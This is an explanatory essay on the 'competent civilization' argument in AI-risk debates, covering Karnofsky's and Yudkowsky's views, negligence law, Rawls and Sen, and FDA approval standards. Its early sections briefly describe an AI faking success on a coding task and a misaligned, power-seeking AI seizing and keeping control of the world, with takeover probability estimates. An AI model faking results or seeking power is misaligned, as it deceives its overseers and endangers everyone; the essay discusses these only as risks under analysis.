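# Reasoning from what a competent civilization would require before acting

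## The argument and where it is used

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often compare the world's conduct with that of an imagined, more competent civilization. They say such a civilization would insist on certain things before building very powerful AI. Because those things are missing, they conclude that going ahead is reckless, or that somebody in particular ought to stop. This competence argument is usually made in a sentence or two, and the people who use it seldom state its premises.

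Holden Karnofsky gave a short version of the argument in July 2025. He had cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and had joined the AI company Anthropic earlier that year. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host Rob Wiblin asked him how far the world was from a rational response to the possible arrival of superintelligent machines. On a scale from 0 to 10, Karnofsky put humanity "pretty close to a 0". He still did not expect disaster. The podcast's summary gives his odds of a good outcome as roughly 50/50 even if people stay reckless, and he sounded slightly more optimistic in the interview, where he said "we'll probably get a happy ending" even after doing a horrible job. He also did not want worried people to leave the AI companies, because he thought their leaving would, on net,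 make things worse.

A listener might put this down to muddle, or to his employer. But the three opinions are consistent, because they answer different questions.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, points out in *The Problem* (2025) that the leading AI companies already aim to build systems general enough to do anything a human can do. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers cannot yet do this with any assurance, though many of the failures are small. Karnofsky distinguishes an AI that does things its makers did not want, such as faking success on a coding task, from a misaligned AI that also seeks power. A power-seeking system much more capable than people might take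 control of the world and keep it, which is the catastrophe most users of the competence argument have in mind. Estimates of the danger are very loose. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance that misaligned AI would control the world, or something broadly similar, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built advanced AI soon and on roughly the existing course.

### The argument in numbered form

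With A for the action and S for the requirement, the premises are:

1. A competent civilization would require S before doing A.
2. S is missing.
3. What a competent civilization would require is a standard for us.

From these, people draw one of two conclusions:

4. Doing A now is reckless.
5. This actor should not do A.

Conclusion 4 is a verdict that conduct falls short of a standard, while Conclusion 5 is a directive about what a particular company, government or person should do now.

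Karnofsky's 2023 essay fits the form closely. His A is any general improvement of AI capabilities beyond the state of the art at the time, along with work on the hardware most useful for large training runs and on algorithms that would advance capabilities. His S is that developers can see how to advance capabilities somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, which would require a science of AI good enough to detect the early signs of any dangerous ability for which people lacked protective measures. He thought S was clearly not met. Information security could take years to build up, nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come, and even decades of preparation might not be enough.

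He imagined a civilization in which everyone shared his views about AI risk and those views survived deliberation. He wrote that it would adopt a global pause backed by regulation, then take small steps for perhaps decades, with further pauses between them. Other writers imagine improving on our civilization in different ways, by adding knowledge, better motives, coordination or time.

### From verdict to directive

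Karnofsky wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," but immediately added that it isn't. He could realistically campaign only for a partial pause, and he described how one might backfire. Researchers might move to countries without a pause. A ban on large training runs might not cover algorithms or chip production, so progress would come in a rush once the ban ended, with a more intense international race. Loopholes might make compliance effectively voluntary, so that only the less cautious developers would continue.

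His opinion of a pause therefore depended on the kind of pause. He thought a moratorium legislated by the US with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and hardware was not limited. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next party in power had a good chance of overturning it. He held both guesses loosely. He applied the same standard in both cases and reached the same verdict on the world's conduct, but he expected the two measures to have different effects.

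So the directive needs at least one premise that the verdict doesn't need. That premise compares the actor's doing A with whatever would happen if the actor held back. The founder of Evitable, a group that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence, briefly supplies it in *AI is not inevitable*, which says that stopping is common sense "if you believe the risk is real, and see no better alternative". The second condition matters because someone can grant that the race is reckless and still refuse to leave it if they see, or think they see, a better alternative.

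A moral rule is one possible substitute for the comparison. Most people accept something like this for littering: even though one wrapper hardly matters, you should act as you would want everyone who thinks like you to act. Karnofsky accepts the rule for littering but denies that it settles anything about AI. He told Wiblin that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from the AI companies, progress would slow slightly, and people who do not believe in the risks, or do not mind them, would quickly take up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowing, other things equal, but expects the overall result to be bad. This is a factual claim about the other players, and in the interview he supports it mainly with his own reading of their attitudes. Someone who thought a walkout on that scale would frighten governments into acting could share his ethics entirely and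 reach the opposite conclusion about what to do.

The verdict is also separate from any forecast. In *Success without dignity*, an earlier essay, Karnofsky expected society's handling of AI risk to look like a "dumpster fire", with fallible alignment measures, standards that companies can game, and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. He still gave humanity a better than one in ten chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if its efforts barely improved. He compares those efforts to a bednet with gaping holes, which may still be of some use, and the person sleeping under it may not get malaria. He thinks humanity could avoid a takeover with the help of AIs of roughly human ability. If those turn out to be fairly easy to align, a few months of their labor could produce more alignment research than people have ever done. He also says that people might handle AI really well "and all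 die anyway".

Pessimists often reject this separation because they believe in what Karnofsky calls the logistic success curve, where partial efforts leave the chance of survival near zero until they pass a critical threshold, after which it rises sharply. If so, missing the bar almost always means dying. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand why anyone would believe in this curve, and failed. He guesses that these pessimists expect any sufficiently capable AI to optimize the world ruthlessly for something, so that slightly wrong aims are as fatal as badly wrong ones.

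### Where the idea comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from MIRI and its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky. A 2014 post on the institute's blog tied the outcome of artificial general intelligence to "civilizational competence". MIRI (2017) announced Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance". *Inadequate Equilibria* is about when a person can expect to do better than the status quo. Yudkowsky's answer depends on whether the surrounding society is adequate, which roughly means that somebody has already made the obvious, easy improvements.

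A society can fail this test even if nobody in it means harm. In one of Yudkowsky's toy models, researchers seek citations and grantmakers seek prestige. A project that would save many lives cheaply but bring neither citations nor prestige goes undone, and a lone altruist in either group struggles to find a partner in the other. An obvious objection to the competence argument is that if S were really necessary, somebody in charge would have required it by now. Anyone who accepts the model should give that objection less weight, though the model does not show that any particular S is necessary.

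Dath ilan is a fictional version of a competent civilization. Yudkowsky invented it in 2014 as a world whose median inhabitant is himself, and he has since written hundreds of pages set there. A few generations before the main events of the fiction, the world's leaders learn of the danger from general AI. They slow or halt several technologies, extend surveillance further than anyone had considered, and move about a fifth of the brightest people into a secret research project. Ordinary citizens never hear of the danger. Yudkowsky has put dath ilan's chance of solving alignment above 97 percent, but he thinks Earth will probably fail.

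A novelist's figure for his own invention is evidence of what he believes and not of much else. Some readers also complained that a population so clever, and so like its author, was less use as a picture of how Earth might be. The details matter all the same, because they show how much the word "competent" can carry. Plenty of people who want a slower and more careful AI industry would presumably hate the secrecy and the surveillance. (The AI 2040 scenario is a later attempt to write out a competent response in detail.)

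Yudkowsky made the comparison without a fictional setting in *AGI Ruin* (2022). His central claim is that developers must align a dangerously capable system on the first try, because failure would kill everyone, and that they are not on course to do so. He wrote that worlds that survive have had a written plan for decades, and that half the people in them who might have gone into string theory went into alignment instead. He added that many worlds that do better in these ways die anyway.

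On Earth, he would settle for a powerful AI that carried out one crucial engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. No one would propose that as a competent civilization's safety standard, but he would accept it because he thinks the alternative is near-certain death. His position shows that an author's verdict on a situation can differ widely from his directive about what to do in it.

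### Arguments it resembles

The competence argument differs from the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with something that might cause serious harm. A defender of strong precaution can stop at the possibility of grave harm. A competent civilization, though, might set a very low bar for a technology whose harms it could repair, so anyone using the competence argument has to say what S is for the technology in question, and why. Karnofsky rejects the precautionary attitude for nearly everything except AI and work that might help someone make bioweapons. He wishes that many technologies governments now regulate heavily could go ahead first, with problems fixed later, as happened with air pollution. He thinks AI is different because it may amount to a second species able to transform the world, and because it could put people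 in wholly new situations faster than they can react.

An expected-value argument, by contrast, compares the options an actor has, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company stays in the race and 21 percent if it leaves, and that everything else is equal. Expected value favors staying, but the race still fails the competent-civilization standard, since such a civilization would accept neither figure. Or suppose that AI would bring cures valuable enough to justify a 5 percent risk today if the only alternative were never to build it. A civilization with time and coordination might also be able to spend ten years reducing the risk to a tenth of a percent. Someone who had only the first two options could take the gamble and still condemn it by that civilization's standard. Expected value can also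 play a part in premise 1, because a competent civilization might well use it to decide where to set S.

Another complaint is that Karnofsky is a hypocrite. He is married to Anthropic's president, and in *We're Not Ready* he disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The essay favored responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits to pausing if its models reach certain dangerous abilities before the matching safeguards are ready. One reader, who agreed with the first half of the essay, wondered how far those interests explained why he preferred such policies to a pause now. That is a fair question, though the answer has no bearing on whether S is missing. It does bear on the directive, because Karnofsky's case for staying in the race relies on his own judgment of what the other companies would do, and a listener has reason to discount that judgment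 when his household profits from the company staying in. But to show that he is inconsistent, a critic would have to show that his low score for humanity commits him to leaving the race, which takes the same extra premise that everyone else needs.

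## What "competent" means and how its requirements could be known

Nobody can check premise 1 by observation, because no competent civilization exists. People who use the argument also rarely say which of our failings such a civilization would lack. Each way the imagined civilization improves on ours is an idealization, and different idealizations can lead to different requirements for the same decision.

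Suppose a lab has a strong AI model and is deciding whether to train a larger one. Its safety tests catch only some kinds of dangerous behavior, and three rival labs are close behind. In the table, one thing improves at a time and the rest stays the same.

| What improves | What the civilization might require before training |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | A pass on a reliable test for dangerous aims. With complete foresight, no test at all, since everyone would already know how the model would turn out. |
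| Motives | A risk worth taking for everyone it falls on, including people who own no shares in the lab. No outside auditors, since nobody would fake a result. |
| Coordination | An agreement among all four labs to wait for better tests, with inspections. |
| Compliance by others | The same restraint from all four labs, without inspections. |
| Time | The best test results that anyone could get in, say, ten years. |
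| Resources | Several independent teams to repeat every test, and a building that thieves cannot get into. |

A more competent civilization would sometimes require less than ours before acting. It would have to gather less evidence if it already knew more, and it would not need auditors if its people were honest. So anyone who says that a competent civilization would insist on outside audits is imagining people about as trustworthy as we are, even if they have improved in other ways. Better motives could make a civilization either more or less cautious. A lab that cared about everyone would worry more about the victims of an accident, but also more about sick people waiting for treatments the new model might help to find. And if its rivals stayed as careless as before, it might train the model anyway to keep a careful lab in the lead, which is close to Karnofsky's reason for staying in the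 race.

Coordination is the ability to reach and enforce an agreement, while compliance is whether other people do their part. When others don't comply, a person's own duties can grow or shrink. The political philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), imagines a wealthy woman, Sandra, who gives away the amount that would end poverty in her country if everyone gave their share. Nobody else gives. Sandra could give far more at little cost to herself, and many people would think she should. In another of Valentini's cases, Jason knows that a court is about to jail an activist unjustly and that a large enough protest would prevent it, but nobody else will come. Protesting alone would achieve nothing and make him enemies, so it is not obvious that he has to do it. The lab may be in both positions at once. If its rivals neglect safety research, it may have to do more than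 its share of that research, but it may have little reason to pause if a pause only works when others join.

Karnofsky's imagined civilization seems to know no more about alignment than we do, which is one reason its pause might last for decades. If he had given it a mature science of alignment, it might have required only a few months of tests.

### Competent people today, or a competent history

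A speaker also has to choose when the competence begins. Competent people might take charge of our world today and inherit four labs in a race and a great deal of published research that can't be withdrawn. Or they might always have been in charge, in which case they might have started work on alignment long before anyone could build a powerful model, and the race might never have begun. Yudkowsky's remark that surviving worlds have had a written plan for decades makes sense only if the competence began long ago, because no lab can now acquire a plan that is decades old.

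What prudence requires can change within hours, as a shipwreck case shows. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American coast from Norfolk, Virginia. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale rose the next morning, and each tug lost a barge. The judge Learned Hand (1932), who wrote the federal appeals court's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, concluded that prudent masters with the latest weather report would have put in at the Breakwater. But he did not blame the masters for keeping on at noon on the 9th, after the storm had broken, because turning back into those seas with barges in tow might have been worse.

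Someone could therefore believe that a civilization with a competent history would have solved alignment before building today's models, and also that competent people who arrived today would let the most careful lab train its next one. Those people might equally decide to shut down all four labs. Unlike a tug in a gale, a lab can stop where it is, although its rivals may carry on. Either decision needs its own argument. People who confuse the two readings judge a present choice by a requirement that only a different past could have met.

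### The reasonable person

Courts have long judged conduct by asking what an imagined person would have done. In negligence law this is the reasonable person, who is more careful than most real people. UEFAP's *The Law of Negligence*, a teaching text, calls him "meticulously careful" and notes that a defendant could not call the passengers of a London bus to testify that they would have done the same.

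The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* tried a similar defense, based on the practice of a whole industry. The tugs had missed the weather reports because their radios, which belonged to the masters and were partly toys, were not working. The owner neither supplied nor checked them, and only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with radios. Hand held that the other lines' practice did not excuse the owner. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

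This is probably the nearest thing in law to premise 1, and it rules out the excuse that nobody else in the industry does any better. But Hand had an easier case than his language suggests. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so he had no settled custom to overrule, and he reasoned that where some people had thought the device necessary, he could at least say that they were right. Radios were also cheap, fairly reliable and already on sale. A lab that skips a well-understood security measure is in much the same position as the tug owner. But a lab that trains a model before anyone has invented a dependable test of the model's aims cannot buy the missing precaution. Its critics have to say that it should have waited to train the model, and the burden of waiting is everything people lose in the meantime.

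Hand gave price an explicit place fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbor with five others and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had been away for twenty-one hours. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out the precaution if

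B < P × L.

Hand gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose it costs $50 a day to keep the bargee aboard, and the barge and her cargo are worth $40,000. On a busy winter day, there is one chance in 500 that she will break loose and sink because he is absent. P × L is then $80, which is more than $50, so the owner is negligent if he lets the man go ashore. In a quiet harbor in summer, the chance might be one in 2,000. P × L is then only $20, so the owner is not negligent. Hand wrote that the danger grows in storms and crowded water, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He did not give up on custom altogether, since he left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night and thought custom might properly decide it.

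Economists later made the formula famous, though Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. Hand reasoned that the bargee could have prevented the sinking but probably not the collision, since the men who adjusted the lines would have ignored him. He therefore let the barge's owner recover in full for the collision but reduced its recovery for the sinking. A precaution counts only for the harm it would have prevented. Similarly, the case for an AI safety test depends on how much of the danger the test would remove, however large the total danger is.

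The reasonable person pays attention and weighs other people's losses fairly, but is better than us in only a few such respects and works among ordinary people. In two cases, Hand set a standard of care that allowed for other people's failures. He thought the owner of the *Anna C* should have expected that, in the haste of wartime, other men might handle her lines carelessly. In *The T.J. Hooper*, he accepted that sound barges would probably have survived the gale, but still held that a master should leave some margin and not expose his tow to everything a fit one would survive.

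### Rawls's just society and Sen's mountains

The American philosopher John Rawls began from the opposite assumption. To find the principles of a just society, he started with what he called ideal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, ideal theory assumes that everyone is generally willing to comply with the chosen principles, and that conditions are good enough for them to do so, with nobody too hungry to think about morality. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, describes the first assumption more strictly, as a society with perfectly just institutions that every person upholds as justice requires. Rawls still assumed scarcity and limited altruism, and he expected the ideal to help later with the problems of an unjust world.

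If we worked out the requirements for AI in this way, we would leave out much of what a real government needs. In a world of strict compliance nobody has to inspect data centers, protect whistleblowers or plan for a lab that lies about its test results. A list of what that civilization would require could therefore be too short for us. (Economists' theory of second best adds the warning that meeting one more of an ideal's conditions can make matters worse while other conditions remain unmet.)

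The economist Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, doubted that anyone needs to know the ideal. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world, he said, does not help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. The United States would be more just if it gave medical insurance to the more than 40 million people then without it, even if every other injustice remained, and nobody needs a picture of the perfectly just society to see that. Such a picture would also not be enough to compare real societies, because they depart from the ideal in several ways at once, and the ideal alone does not determine how to weigh one departure against another.

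Both halves of Sen's argument apply to the lab. Anyone can see, without imagining a competent civilization, that testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons is better than not testing it, other things being equal. But suppose one lab tests its models thoroughly and stores them where a thief could copy them, while another has excellent security and hardly tests. A competent civilization would require both precautions, but a government couldn't tell from that which lab is more dangerous, or which fault to fix first if it could only fix one.

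Sen's critics have good replies. An essay in La Vie des idées points out that everyone knows how to measure a mountain, whereas arguments about justice are partly about what to measure. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing About Justice?*, adds that Sen's examples are too easy. Nobody needs a theory to condemn famine or arbitrary arrest, but people disagree about whether arbitrary arrest is worse than widespread destitution, and a general account of justice may help there. She also thinks that if a society can become fully just, we have an interest in knowing at what point it does, because that tells us whether to keep changing things.

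That last reply matters most for AI, because a requirement is a cutoff. Suppose the lab's new model has a one in three chance of causing a disaster and each of its three rivals' models has a one in two chance. The lab is the safest of the four, but few people would say that this meets a competent civilization's bar. Rankings alone can't establish when a model is safe enough to train. But a government choosing between two bills can often rank them without knowing the cutoff. The imagined civilization is more useful for the verdict than for the directive, and Sen's argument counts most against people who expect it to supply both.

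### Whose opinions does the civilization hold?

Listeners may suspect that people who describe a competent civilization are only describing their own views. Karnofsky openly described a civilization in which everyone shared his views about AI risk, and Yudkowsky made himself the median inhabitant of dath ilan. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible could likewise imagine sensible people who were appalled by cancer, built AI quickly and thought our hesitation superstitious. Appealing to "a competent civilization" cannot settle which of them is right, because each has assumed his own conclusion in describing it.

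Sen wanted reasoning about justice to be open to distant and unfamiliar points of view, and Valentini asks what it should do with people who believe that women are inferior to men. If it gives their view full standing, the participants may agree on almost nothing, but if it excludes that view, it has already assumed moral equality. Defining "competent" raises a similar dilemma. The word might mean only that a civilization is good at getting what it wants, but then a competent civilization of gamblers might require nothing before building superintelligence. Or it might include a strong preference for avoiding extinction over faster progress, but then the civilization's requirements follow almost from the definition and will persuade few people who don't already accept them.

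Imagining better versions of ourselves is still a respectable way to think. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation in defense of idealization, notes that philosophers have often explained what is good or right by what rational or fully informed versions of us would endorse. A lab employee might use the imagined civilization to set aside the share price and the rivalry with a competing lab, and find no other reason to train the model next month. He learns something from this even though every opinion in the exercise is his own, but his listeners learn less because they cannot tell whether he also set aside some good reasons. They might trust him more if he sometimes concluded that the civilization would go against his own preferences, for example by dropping a restriction he likes.

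A speaker who is projecting may still be right that S is necessary, but he may have no evidence beyond his own conviction. To give other people a reason to believe premise 1, he needs support that does not depend on their sharing his outlook.

### Evidence that does not depend on the speaker

He could try to calculate the requirement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, everyone agrees that each six months of further testing costs the world $20 billion in delayed benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. The first figure divided by the second is one in 50,000. By Hand's formula, the civilization should require another six months of tests if they would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than that, and let the lab go ahead if they would lower it by less. This does derive S, and people who disagree widely about the danger can accept it. If six months of tests removes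 a hundredth of the danger, someone who puts the danger at 20 percent expects a reduction of one in 500, and someone who puts it at half a percent expects one in 20,000. Both reductions are larger than one in 50,000, so both people should want the tests. Only someone whose estimate was below 0.2 percent would decline.

The agreement depends on the inputs, though. An optimist might expect AI to cure so many diseases that six months of delay costs $2 trillion. The cutoff is then one in 500, which leaves even the person with the 20 percent estimate exactly undecided. Someone who counts all the people who might be born over the next million years would price extinction far above $1,000 trillion, and might never let the testing end. The calculation also works only if waiting reduces the danger. If the three rivals carry on, six months of delay at one lab might remove none of it, so the speaker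 has to state his assumptions about compliance before doing the arithmetic. Hand thought his algebra would "possibly" bring the idea into relief. It does help people see where they disagree, and for AI they mostly disagree about the numbers that matter.

Agreement among people with opposed views is harder to explain as projection. An enthusiast who expects enormous benefits from AI and a pessimist who expects extinction could both say that a competent lab would protect its trained models from thieves. The enthusiast wants to protect an investment, and the pessimist wants to keep the models away from people even more reckless than the lab. Because they share so little else, their agreement is some evidence that the requirement doesn't come from the peculiarities of either one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought political justification should begin from what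 people hold in common. Sen thought people could agree on many particular comparisons without agreeing on a complete ranking.

Evidence from agreement between opponents is biased toward weak requirements, because opponents are much less likely to agree on a pause of several decades than on locks on the doors. Their failure to agree is not good evidence against a requirement, since some of the people who reject it may have money at stake. The tug owners, polled in 1928, might well have voted against buying radios. How people came to agree also matters more than how many of them agree, since ten researchers who formed their opinions from the same few essays don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

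What careful people do under similar conditions can be better evidence than what anyone says. Hand had to decide what prudent masters would have done with a weather report that the two tugs never received, which is a question of the same form as premise 1. He had unusually good evidence, because four other tows had put in at the Breakwater the day before the gale after a milder forecast. The first master decided to put in because of that forecast and a falling barometer, and the other three followed. Hand reasoned that if the milder report was enough for them, the stronger one should have removed any doubt. These men were in the same waters on the same day, had their own voyages to finish, and did not know that a court would ever ask about their decisions. Their choices were not fully independent, since the later masters were partly following the first, and Hand allowed that the first might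 have been too cautious.

The *Hooper*'s master testified that he too would have turned back if he had heard the report. Hand gave this answer less weight because the question had described the report as a "storm warning", and the master had seized on the phrase. A person asked what a competent civilization would require before building something that might kill everyone is answering a similarly loaded question.

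For AI, the nearest equivalents of the four masters are probably the regulators who decide when a new drug can go on sale or a new plant can start up. They make real decisions under uncertainty, and most of them formed their habits without thinking about superintelligence, so those habits can't be a projection of the speaker's views about AI. But the speaker still chooses which regulators to copy, and he can bias the result by choosing strict ones. He needs to judge them by the benefits they delayed as well as the accidents they prevented. Even regulators with excellent records have usually dealt with products that fail one at a time, and they can withdraw a bad one after it has hurt some people. Their practice is therefore better evidence about who should have to prove that a system is safe, and who should check the proof, than about how much risk to accept from a system that might be impossible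 to withdraw.

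## What drug regulators require before approval

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company pays for the tests. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

A drug company usually begins with laboratory and animal tests, which identify some toxic drugs early and help it choose a first dose for people. It then sends the FDA its plan for human trials, and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. In phase 1, between about 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so researchers can see how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it helps. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment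 in hundreds or thousands of patients, who are usually assigned to one or the other at random. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that could lead qualified experts to fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A trial needs controls because some patients would get better without the drug, others improve because they expect to, and hopeful doctors may see progress that isn't there.

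Every drug has side effects, so the FDA does not require a drug to be harmless. The riskier a drug is, the more certain the FDA must be of its benefits. Anyone who cites drug regulation as a reason to ban AI until somebody proves it harmless is therefore asking for more than drug regulators do.

### How the standard arose

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as a raspberry-flavored syrup. The company had checked the syrup's taste but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the syrup only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling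 the drug.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more. While she and the company argued, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had few cases, mostly from samples the company had given doctors.

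Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required proof of effectiveness as well as safety and ended approval by default. This was odd because thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the US market using the 1938 law. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years investigating drug prices and exaggerated claims, and the scandal gave him the votes to pass a bill that mostly addressed other problems.

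The FDA's rules came out of two disasters and some legislative luck. They may still be good rules, but this history weakens the idea that they show what careful people would require if they thought the matter through in advance.

### Approving bad drugs and withholding good ones

A regulator can approve a drug that harms people or does nothing for them, or it can withhold a drug that would have helped. Both mistakes can kill, but the harm from a bad drug is easier to see because its victims can be identified and can sue. When a good drug arrives two years late, the people who died in the meantime appear to have died of their disease, and their families may never hear of the drug. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for blocking thalidomide, but a reviewer probably wouldn't get one for approving a drug quickly. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find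 no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Patients can change these incentives if they organize, as AIDS activists did when they protested at the agency's headquarters in 1988, but most patients don't know when a drug that could help them is being withheld.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the decade or so before the amendments, and only about 16 a year afterwards. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman used data from the earlier years to fit a formula that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market. The formula predicted no such fall, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worthless. If companies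 had sold many useless drugs before 1962, doctors should have tried them and given them up, but he found little sign of this in the sales figures. He concluded that the amendments had kept out good drugs along with bad ones, and compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

Peltzman's critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that research productivity had dropped about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that American regulation explains some but not all of the decline. Peltzman's test for useless drugs also assumes that doctors can tell when a drug doesn't work, but the case for controlled trials is that they often can't. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had allowed between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged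 about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Peltzman gives good reason to think that the amendments deprived patients of some useful drugs, but he doesn't establish that they did more harm than good.

### Choosing an error rate

In a typical phase 3 trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this chance should be to minimize expected harm to patients. The best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly. By this calculation, the usual 2.5 percent rule is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

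In the working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a new drug is equally likely to work or to have only side effects. Approving a drug that doesn't work harms each patient by c₁, which they set at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Rejecting a drug that works harms each patient by c₂, the average burden of the disease.

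| Disease | Burden of the disease, c₂ | Patients in each arm of the best trial | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

For a trial of a given size, their cost formula implies that the regulator should approve the drug whenever

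(probability of these results if the drug works) ÷ (probability of these results if it is useless) > c₁ ÷ c₂.

For pancreatic cancer, c₁ ÷ c₂ is about 0.1, meaning that rejecting a working drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. The regulator should therefore approve the drug even if the results are several times more likely for a useless drug than for a working one. For prostate cancer the ratio is 1.4, so the regulator should approve the drug only if the results are more likely for a working drug than for a useless one.

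The size of the trial also matters. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is smaller than the one for prostate cancer, because pancreatic cancer affects far fewer people and because waiting for results does more harm to patients outside the trial when the disease is worse. In a smaller trial, the regulator can't be strict about useless drugs without also rejecting many good ones. If the pancreatic trial had as many patients as the prostate one, the same formula would put the best rate at about 5 percent instead of 28. The disease's burden and the trial's size each account for a four- or fivefold difference in the best rate between the two cancers.

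The figure of 28 percent depends on the generous assumption that a wrongly rejected drug would have cured every patient, though. If the drug would have removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two mistakes would be about equally harmful and the best rate would be much lower. Even so, a competent regulator would not use the same cutoff for every disease, and would sometimes be much less cautious than the FDA has been.

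### Changes to the standard in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has moved toward this kind of reasoning. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek point out in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the agency no longer insists on a fixed limit on false positives when a company brings substantial prior information. According to HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a company can instead propose a rule that weighs the seriousness of the disease and the consequences of a mistake.

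A month later, Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's center for biologics, and Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. The FDA had read the 1962 law as requiring two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. An inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argued that companies now understand a drug's biology so well that few inert substances reach these trials.

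Whether they are right depends on how many of the drugs in final trials actually work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial passes 90 percent of the good ones and 2.5 percent of the useless ones. If half the drugs work, requiring one trial lets through 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones. A second trial would reject nearly all of those useless drugs, but also 45 of the good ones. If only one drug in 20 works, a single trial lets through 45 good drugs and about 24 useless ones, so about a third of the approved drugs do nothing, and few people would want to skip the second trial. The FDA accepts this principle in its June 2026 draft, where it warns that the usual 2.5 percent may be too lax when a drug's prospects were poor to begin with.

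The change is smaller than it sounds. The law has allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with a single pivotal trial. The June draft doesn't change the statute and isn't binding. Still, the law firm Arnold & Porter thinks it could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

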